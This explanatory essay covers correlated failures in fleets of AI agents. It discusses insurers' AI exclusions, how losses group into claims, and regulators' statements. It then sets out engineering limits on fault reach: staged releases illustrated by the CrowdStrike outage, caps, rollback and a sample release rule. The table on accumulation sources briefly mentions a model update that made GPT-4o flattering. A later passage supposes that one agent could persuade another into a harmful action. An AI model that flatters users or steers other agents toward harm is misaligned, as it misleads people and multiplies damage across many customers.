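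Kevin Kalinich, who heads the cyber business at the insurance broker Aon, told the Financial Times in late 2025 that the insurance industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company's agent, but not an upstream failure that caused a thousand losses at once (Tom's Hardware, *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits*). The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* gives the number as 1,000 or 10,000 claims.

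The comparison depends on the size of each claim. A thousand claims of $400,000 total $400 million, which the industry can afford, according to Kalinich. A thousand claims of $400 million total $400 billion, far beyond the capacity that Trout and colleagues describe. The problem for insurers is therefore the total due at once, and the number of claims is a poor measure of it.

### Exclusions

In response, the insurers AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US state regulators by late 2025 to let them exclude AI from business policies. WR Berkley's proposed wording would exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions.

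In January 2026 ISO, which drafts standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Jergler (2026) describes them in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to harm from a company's products and completed work.

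Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, reports that AIG, WR Berkley, Chubb, Travelers and Berkshire Hathaway had filed by April to adopt these forms or their own equivalents. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* cites a report that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of such requests. It is unclear what happened to Great American's request.

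By mid-2026, a review of state filings had found 2,369 exclusion records in force across 49 states. That count doesn't show how many businesses have lost cover, because one filing can apply to many policies or to none. In July, an executive at ISO's parent company who helped write the forms told Jergler that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them.

One reason for these exclusions is that AI systems can share faults. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, gives the example of a miscalibrated camera system that approves an entire defective production run and causes thousands of identical claims. Insurers have little loss history from which to price such a risk. But an exclusion for everything that arises from generative AI also removes cover for isolated errors, which insurers can pool. Some Chubb policies took a narrower approach, covering certain AI incidents but excluding events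 that could cause widespread, simultaneous harm.

The ISO forms would also make little difference to a refund agent, because a wrong refund is a financial loss and not one of the injuries the forms list. Companies usually insure such losses through professional liability or cyber policies.

John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said broad AI exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" and that there had been very few claims so far (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Marsh earns money by arranging cover, so it has an interest in keeping policies broad. We can also learn little about rare shared faults from a short record with few claims.

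### One claim or ten thousand

Even an insured company may not know how much it would receive after a shared fault. In a commentary for the law firm Slaughter and May, Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan explain that an insurer might treat an AI tool's repeated error as many separate claims, or as one claim with a single limit and a single deductible (the part of each claim that the company pays itself).

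Suppose a policy has a €1,000 deductible and a €1 million limit for each claim, with no limit on the total. If a fault costs 1,000 customers €5,000 each, the insurer pays €1 million if the losses count as one claim but €4 million if they count as separate claims. If a fault costs 10,000 customers €40 each, the insurer pays €399,000 for one claim and nothing for separate claims, because every loss is below the deductible.

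Insurers, like anyone drawing an F-N curve, have to decide what counts as one event. Trout and colleagues note that billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two. They propose that AI insurance policies state in advance how losses will be grouped into events, for example whether similar errors from one bad dataset count as one.

### Where losses could accumulate

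Trout and colleagues list six ways in which many policyholders could suffer losses together.

| Source | What could happen | Evidence or precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Law | One ruling makes many companies liable | Liability insurance nearly collapsed in the 1980s, partly for this reason |
| Cloud services | An outage stops many agents | Three companies supply about 60% of the cloud services agents use |
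| Tools and applications | One bug affects every customer | Researchers found a flaw in all Salesforce Agentforce agents |
| Model providers | A flaw reaches every application built on a model | OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o |
| Weaknesses in nearly all models | One attack works on most agents | Demonstrations only |
| Interaction between agents | Agents amplify one another's errors | Experiments and small public examples |

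The first source is a court decision that makes each agent error more expensive for every company at once. It involves no software fault, and the agents make the same errors as before.

They also give two reasons why a flaw at one model provider might do less damage: providers run several types of model that fail in different ways, and most application developers keep a backup from another provider. They give no figure for the second claim. A backup is most useful when the main model stops responding. If the main model gives plausible wrong answers, nobody may know to switch, and evidence from Kim and colleagues suggests that the backup could make some of the same mistakes.

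For now, insurers limit their exposure through exclusions and low limits. Trout and colleagues found specialist AI policies with limits of up to $50 million. They recommend excluding losses that start with a model provider until insurers can assess them. This exclusion would be hard to apply because, without good logs, it is often impossible to tell whether the model or the customer's configuration caused an error. The exclusion would also leave companies without cover for the largest events.

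They suggest that a disaster with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost the US economy several trillion dollars over five years if insurers withdrew cover, companies stopped adopting AI and investors lost confidence. They don't estimate the probability of this scenario, so it can't be plotted on an FD curve, which shows frequency against damage. Many of the people involved have a commercial interest in AI insurance. The lead author works for a company that specialises in it, and the contributors include Kalinich and other staff of QBE, Generali and Aon. The paper says that contributors don't necessarily endorse every claim.

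They want the industry's modellers to estimate the loss from AI failures that insurers should expect once in 100 or 250 years, as modellers already do for storms. That estimate would be more useful than the scenario. A once-in-250-years loss is the point on an FD curve where the yearly frequency is 0.004, so insurers already use this kind of curve under a different name.

### What regulators have said

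Financial authorities have noticed the risk, but their statements on correlated agents seem few and general. Ross and colleagues cite a December 2025 report from the scientific committee that advises the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the EU financial system as a whole. By their account of it, institutions that adopt similar models may behave more alike and become harder to supervise.

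The Mills Review of AI in retail finance, from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, warns that regulators may be unable to identify who is responsible when autonomous agents make decisions, as quoted by Reed and colleagues. A shared fault would make this harder, since the affected firms could all blame the same provider. Trout and colleagues report that the House of Commons Treasury Committee has called for work on AI scenarios. They suggest that the US Federal Insurance Office, which asks insurers each year to model a terrorist attack, could choose an attack that involves AI.

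Regulators can miss a shared fault when rules measure harm separately at each firm. The EU rule on computer incidents at banks has a threshold of 10% of a service's clients, or 100,000 clients. Suppose a shared model fails 5% of clients at each of 20 banks, each with 500,000 clients. Each bank would have 25,000 affected clients, which is below the threshold, but the fault would affect 500,000 people in total. The banks might still have to report it on other grounds, such as its duration, but someone would then have to recognise that all 20 reports were about the same event. Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft funded, propose extending regulation to AI suppliers as well as users. A regulator with that power could ask the model provider how many customers the fault had affected.

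## Limiting how many customers one fault can reach

A company can't rule out shared faults, but it can limit how many cases each one spoils. The size of an event is roughly the product of four numbers:

Size = cases per hour × share of the fleet exposed × share of cases the fault affects × hours until someone stops it

A fleet that handles 10,000 cases a day averages about 417 an hour. If a fault causes an error in every case and engineers stop it after two hours, it reaches about 833 customers, assuming one case each. If only 1% of the fleet is running the faulty version, the fault reaches about eight customers.

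| Fault | Share of fleet exposed | Share of cases affected | Hours | Cases spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total failure | 100% | 100% | 2 | 833 |
| Total failure during a 1% release | 1% | 100% | 2 | 8 |
| Quiet fault for six weeks | 100% | 0.8% | 1,008 | 3,360 |
| Quiet fault in a tenth of the fleet | 10% | 0.8% | 1,008 | 336 |

If any of these numbers changes during the event, such as when traffic doubles in the evening, the company has to calculate each period separately and add the results.

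### Releasing a change in stages

In a staged release, a small part of the fleet gets a new version first, and the rest gets it later if nothing goes wrong. Engineers call the first stage a canary. Google's *Canarying Releases* gives the example of a web service whose new version fails 20% of requests. If 5% of the traffic goes to that version, only 1% of all requests fail.

Releasing a change in stages exposes less of the fleet to a fault, but it also delays good changes, including security fixes. Engineers have to record errors separately for each version, because an overall failure rate of 1% could be mistaken for normal variation even if the new version caused every failure.

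Google reports that changes to software or configuration trigger most of its incidents. The navigation company Waze estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, according to Google Cloud's *Canary analysis*. The share could well be lower for AI agents, because their faults are often harder to notice than a crashed app.

The way a company selects the 1% also affects how many customers a fault can reach. If it sends a random 1% of requests to the new version, a customer who makes 30 requests has a 26% chance of encountering that version at least once. If it instead assigns each customer to one version, only 1% of customers can encounter it. An agent that can spend money or change records needs further limits. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) suggests restricting the trial version's tools, number of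 tool calls, data access and spending. The agent must not modify itself during the trial, or engineers would be monitoring a version they had not tested.

A company can also test a new version before any customer uses it. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent whose developers ran new versions on a separate test channel. A reviewer's average score there fell from 8.5 out of 10 in mid-May to 2.9 at the end of June, while scores for the public version stayed flat. The developers had been changing how the agent reconnected after a dropped session, which may have caused the decline. The cause is less certain than the decline itself, because almost all the test scores came from one person and the lowest came a week after the developers had removed one of the suspect changes.

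### An update sent to everyone at once

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but the disruption was broad because many large organisations used CrowdStrike's software.

CrowdStrike released the faulty update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The company already released its main software in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But the faulty update was a configuration file that described suspicious behaviour to look for, and CrowdStrike did not stage those files. Customers who had chosen to stay on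 an older version could still receive it.

The file had passed the company's checks. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that files of this type had 21 fields, while the software on each computer supplied only 20 values. All 12 automated test cases accepted any value in the 21st field, so the software never tried to read a 21st value. The four earlier files of this type also accepted any value there, and they had worked. One of the new entries in July required a particular value in that field, and the software crashed when it tried to read a 21st value from its list of 20.

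If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of the roughly 8.5 million computers it crashed, about 85,000 would have crashed, and crashes are easy to notice. Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair those that had already crashed. The number of computers online did not return to about 99% of its usual level until 29 July.

CrowdStrike now releases these files to successively larger groups and collects data for a while before each expansion. It tests every new file in more depth, and the software checks the length of its list before reading from it. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) adds that customers can keep a particular version of the files and set different schedules for test machines, office computers and critical systems. The software can also recognise repeated crashes and switch to a safe mode. The company has not published a measure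 of how much these changes reduce the risk. The files exist to counter new attacks quickly, so releasing them more slowly leaves some computers unprotected for longer.

Sixteen months later, Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, had the same gap. It released software in stages, but configuration changes reached the whole network within seconds. InfoQ (2026) reports that one outage in November 2025 lasted about two hours and ten minutes, and that another in December affected about 28% of the applications behind the network for 25 minutes. Cloudflare acknowledged that such speed is rarely necessary. It has since finished the work to stage configuration changes too, which it says would have avoided both outages.

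An agent's prompt, settings and help articles are its configuration. A company that releases new models in stages but edits the prompt for all customers at once makes the same mistake as CrowdStrike and Cloudflare.

### Errors too rare for a small stage

Spotify says a 1% rollout stage is large enough to detect a fivefold increase in crashes but too small to detect subtle effects.

Suppose customers complain about 2% of cases for ordinary reasons, and a fault raises that to 2.8%. The company needs about 3,000 cases on the new version to have a 90% chance of detecting the rise, if it accepts a false alarm for one harmless update in 20. The whole fleet handles that many cases in about seven hours, but a 1% stage takes 30 days.

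The fault spoils about 24 cases before complaints reveal it, whether it runs in the full fleet or in a 1% stage, because the stage handles fewer cases per day but takes proportionally longer to produce enough complaints. Staging still limits the damage after that. If engineers need another day to find the cause, the fault spoils 80 more cases in the full fleet and about one in the 1% stage.

The greater danger is ending the stage too soon. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends giving a new prompt 5–10% of traffic and monitoring it for 24–48 hours. For this fleet, that means 500 to 2,000 cases and roughly a 40% to 80% chance of detecting the fault. If the company misses the fault, all customers get the new prompt.

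Longer stages conflict with frequent releases. Google strongly advises running one canary at a time because overlapping trials make it hard to tell which change caused a problem. Anthropic had this difficulty with its three overlapping changes to Claude Code. A company that released a new version every day would have to expose 30% of the fleet to get 3,000 cases before the next release, and a total failure would then reach 250 customers in two hours.

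Releasing in several stages is a reasonable compromise. A few hours at 1% can reveal total failures, and larger stages over the following days can reveal smaller failures. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic has promised gradual releases, longer trial periods, and broader tests of every prompt change.

### Faults that reach every stage together

Staged releases don't protect against a fault that affects old and new versions at the same time. For example, if every version of an agent miscalculates deadlines on 29 February, each version will pass every stage in the preceding months, and then the whole fleet will fail on the same morning.

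A wrong help article has the same effect if every copy of the agent reads it. The agent's old and new versions get worse together, so comparing them shows no difference. Google therefore recommends checking results against a fixed standard as well as against the old version. The company could also release the article in stages, so that only some copies can read it at first.

An outage at a supplier, or a power cut like the one that delayed Waymo's cars, affects all the copies that depend on the same service. A small rollout stage may not reveal this weakness, because 1% of the fleet may never create enough load to cause a queue. A trial at a quiet time of day may miss it for the same reason.

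Customers' requests sometimes change during the trial, for example when a shop starts its winter sale. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that staged release of models under such conditions has been the subject of little formal study. Staged release is especially awkward if the company built the new version in response to the change, because the unusual data may have distorted that version too.

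### Pinned versions, separate groups and a second model

A company that rents a model can often pin it, which means staying on one fixed version until the company chooses to switch. The provider's next update then doesn't reach the company's customers until the company has tested it. But the company goes without the provider's improvements in the meantime, and it must switch when the provider retires the old version. Pinning the weights doesn't prevent faults in the prompt, tools or servers. Anthropic's routing error, for example, made answers worse even though the weights had not changed.

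Pinning works better if it covers every layer. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends recording which version of the model, prompt, tools and policy the agent used in each case. After a fault, those records would also help the company identify the affected customers.

A company could go further and permanently divide its customers into groups that run different versions. With ten equal groups, a fault in one version reaches 1,000 of the 10,000 daily cases. If each group has its own independent faults, events are a tenth as large but ten times as frequent, so the average harm stays the same. The average falls only if the company uses the faults found in one group to prevent faults in the others.

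The company could send each update to one group per week, but the tenth group would then get a repair nine weeks after the first. Engineers would also have to maintain ten versions, and new faults would always reach the same group first unless the company changed the order. Grouping doesn't help if all the versions share a faulty tool or document.

If a company sends half its cases to a second provider's model, a fault in either provider's weights or servers can reach only half the cases. The company has to write and test a second prompt and monitor both models. Faults in shared tools and documents still reach everyone, and different models can make the same mistakes. A second model kept only as a backup may be slow when it is needed, because if one of the three dominant providers fails, many of its customers could switch to the other two at once.

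### Caps, delays and ways to undo

An hourly cap limits what the whole fleet can do, whatever the cause of the fault. Suppose a refund agent normally pays out €10,000 an hour and the company sets a cap of €15,000. If a fault multiplies every refund by ten, the fleet reaches the cap in nine minutes and overpays customers by €13,500. Payments must then stay blocked until a person has investigated, or the company would lose another €13,500 in the next hour.

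The cap belongs in the payment system, where one counter can cover every copy. If 200 copies each had a separate cap of €15,000, they could pay out €3 million between them.

Caps miss small overpayments and any underpayments. If a fault raised every refund by 30%, the fleet would pay €13,000 an hour and never reach the cap. If it halved them, the total would fall further below the cap. A cap can also block correct refunds on a busy day, such as the day after a product recall.

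A cap is most valuable for fast, irreversible actions. The storage-tidying agent from the earlier example would have deleted 100 customers' files, instead of all 10,000, by the time the alarm stopped it after 27 minutes if it had been capped at 100 deletions an hour. But the cap would also make 10,000 correct deletions take more than four days.

Delaying an action gives the company time to cancel it. If refunds are held for 24 hours and engineers stop a total failure after two hours, they can cancel the waiting refunds before anyone loses money. But every customer who is owed a refund waits an extra day. The delay also does little against a fault that goes unnoticed for six weeks, which would spoil 3,280 cases instead of 3,360.

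Making actions reversible is better where possible. If deleted files stay in a recycle bin for 30 days, and that six-week fault deletes 80 customers' files a day, the company can restore files for 2,400 of the 3,360 customers. The other 960 lost theirs in the first 12 days, and those files are no longer in the bin. The bin takes up storage, and customers who want private data erased must wait longer. Some actions can't be reversed, such as giving medical advice that a customer has already followed.

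### Stopping and going back

An automatic stop shortens the time a fault lasts. If a program halts the fleet one minute after a total failure begins, the failure spoils about seven cases instead of 833. Rollback then restores the previous version. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* suggests triggers such as leaked data or an unusual pattern of tool calls, which could reveal a fault even when the agent's replies sound normal.

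The metric that triggers a stop must be measured over a period that matches the length of the trial. Google warns against judging a 30-minute canary trial by errors per hour, because that figure includes errors from before the trial began. Someone must also have the authority to stop a release.

False alarms are the main drawback of halting the fleet automatically. If a program checks the fleet every hour and each check has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, it will halt a healthy fleet about nine times a year. Each halt is a simultaneous failure for every customer who needs an answer. Halting only the newest version avoids most of that harm, as long as the old version is still running and can handle the extra cases.

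Fast rollback needs preparation. In a blue/green deployment, a company keeps two complete systems and switches traffic between them, so it can easily switch back. Google points out that this takes twice the resources. If the company moves all traffic in one step, it also exposes the whole fleet to the new version.

Rollback doesn't fix a weakness that the previous version also has. It also doesn't help when the cause is outside the new version, such as a supplier's outage. And a fault that doesn't move any measurement far enough won't trigger an automatic stop, so somebody has to look for it.

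### The risk that a shared model leaves

These measures make events smaller, but adding more copies of the agent does not. Nagaraj and Lee prove this for a simple mathematical model in which each agent's harm combines an independent part, which averages μ, and a common shock of size M, which hits every agent at once with probability p.

In a very large fleet the independent parts average out. The average harm per agent is then close to μ in ordinary periods and M + μ during a shock. They measure risk by expected shortfall, here over the worst 5% of periods. If shocks are rarer than that, they all fall within the worst periods, and expected shortfall approaches

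Floor = μ + M·p / 0.05

With μ = 0.15, M = 1 and p = 0.03, three-fifths of the worst periods contain a shock. The floor is 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75 however many agents the company adds, compared with an average harm of 0.18.

The same reasoning applies to the worst 5% of days for Fleets A and B. If each handled a million cases a day, both would average 1,000 errors a day. On their worst days, Fleet A would average about 1,065 errors and Fleet B would average 20,000.

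Nagaraj and Lee conclude that only two measures lower the floor for irreversible harm. A company can prevent the harmful action, for example by removing the agent's permission to delete records, or it can expose less of the fleet to the common shock. Better review after the fact does not lower the floor. In their example, the floor is 0.304 if every agent is exposed and 0.013 if 1% are, close to the 0.01 that would remain without any shock. Preventing 99% of the extra harm when every agent is exposed also lowers the floor to 0.013.

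The result about review follows directly from assuming that review comes too late to change anything. That is reasonable for an agent that deletes everything in ten minutes, but if an agent deletes files at a steady rate all day, stopping it after two hours saves most of them. Faster detection also lowers M when errors build up over time. If Fleet B's failures ended after two hours instead of a full day, its floor would fall to a twelfth of its current value.

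They also describe staged release as a way to reduce the exposed share, but it does so only while the release is in progress. Once every copy has the new version, the exposed share is 100% again for any fault that went undetected during the stages.

If agents can send one another messages, one agent can persuade another to take a harmful action, so limiting which agents may contact each other becomes a third way to lower the floor. Nagaraj and Lee conjecture that even a fleet in which every agent runs a different model can have a floor, if agents defer to one another more in a crisis. No experiment has tested this yet.

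All the numbers are illustrative. The probability of a common shock is the hardest to estimate, since a company may have had at most one fleet-wide event in its history. The theorem is still a good reason not to count extra copies as protection.

### A sample release rule

A release rule for agents could limit both the failure rate per case and the number of customers one fault can reach. The rule below illustrates this for a refund agent that handles 10,000 cases a day. No regulator seems to have adopted a rule like it, and the numbers would differ for other agents.

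1. The new version makes at most 12 errors in 10,000 recorded cases, drawn from at least 30 different days.
2. No single fault can spoil more than 500 cases, or cause more than 20 actions that nobody can undo, before the company stops it.

The first part limits scattered errors. If cases are independent, a version with a true error rate of 0.2% would pass about 4% of the time, while one with Fleet A's rate of 0.1% would pass about 79%.

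The limit of 500 comes from the earlier example of a support team that can correct 500 wrong refunds a day. It applies to every fault, including those triggered by a date, a document or a supplier. With this limit, the event-size formula gives deadlines for finding a fault once the whole fleet is exposed.

| Share of cases the fault spoils | Time until it has spoiled 500 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 72 minutes |
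| 10% | 12 hours |
| 0.8% | 6 days |
| 0.1% | 50 days |

An automatic stop could meet the first two deadlines. To meet the third, the company could keep a tenth of its customers on the old version for a week after each release. If 2% of cases normally lead to a complaint, comparing the two groups would probably reveal a fault in the new version in about three days. The comparison would miss faults that affect both versions, so the company would also need to compare each week's complaints with a fixed standard.

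The last deadline is much harder to meet, because comparing complaints in the same way would take about half a year. If the agent's usual error rate is 0.1%, the company could instead have people check about 240 randomly chosen cases a day. This would give it a 90% chance of noticing within 50 days that the rate had doubled.

The company would often detect a fault too late to keep it within the limit of 20 irreversible actions. It would need a cap in the payment system or the database that blocks the twenty-first such action until a person approves it.
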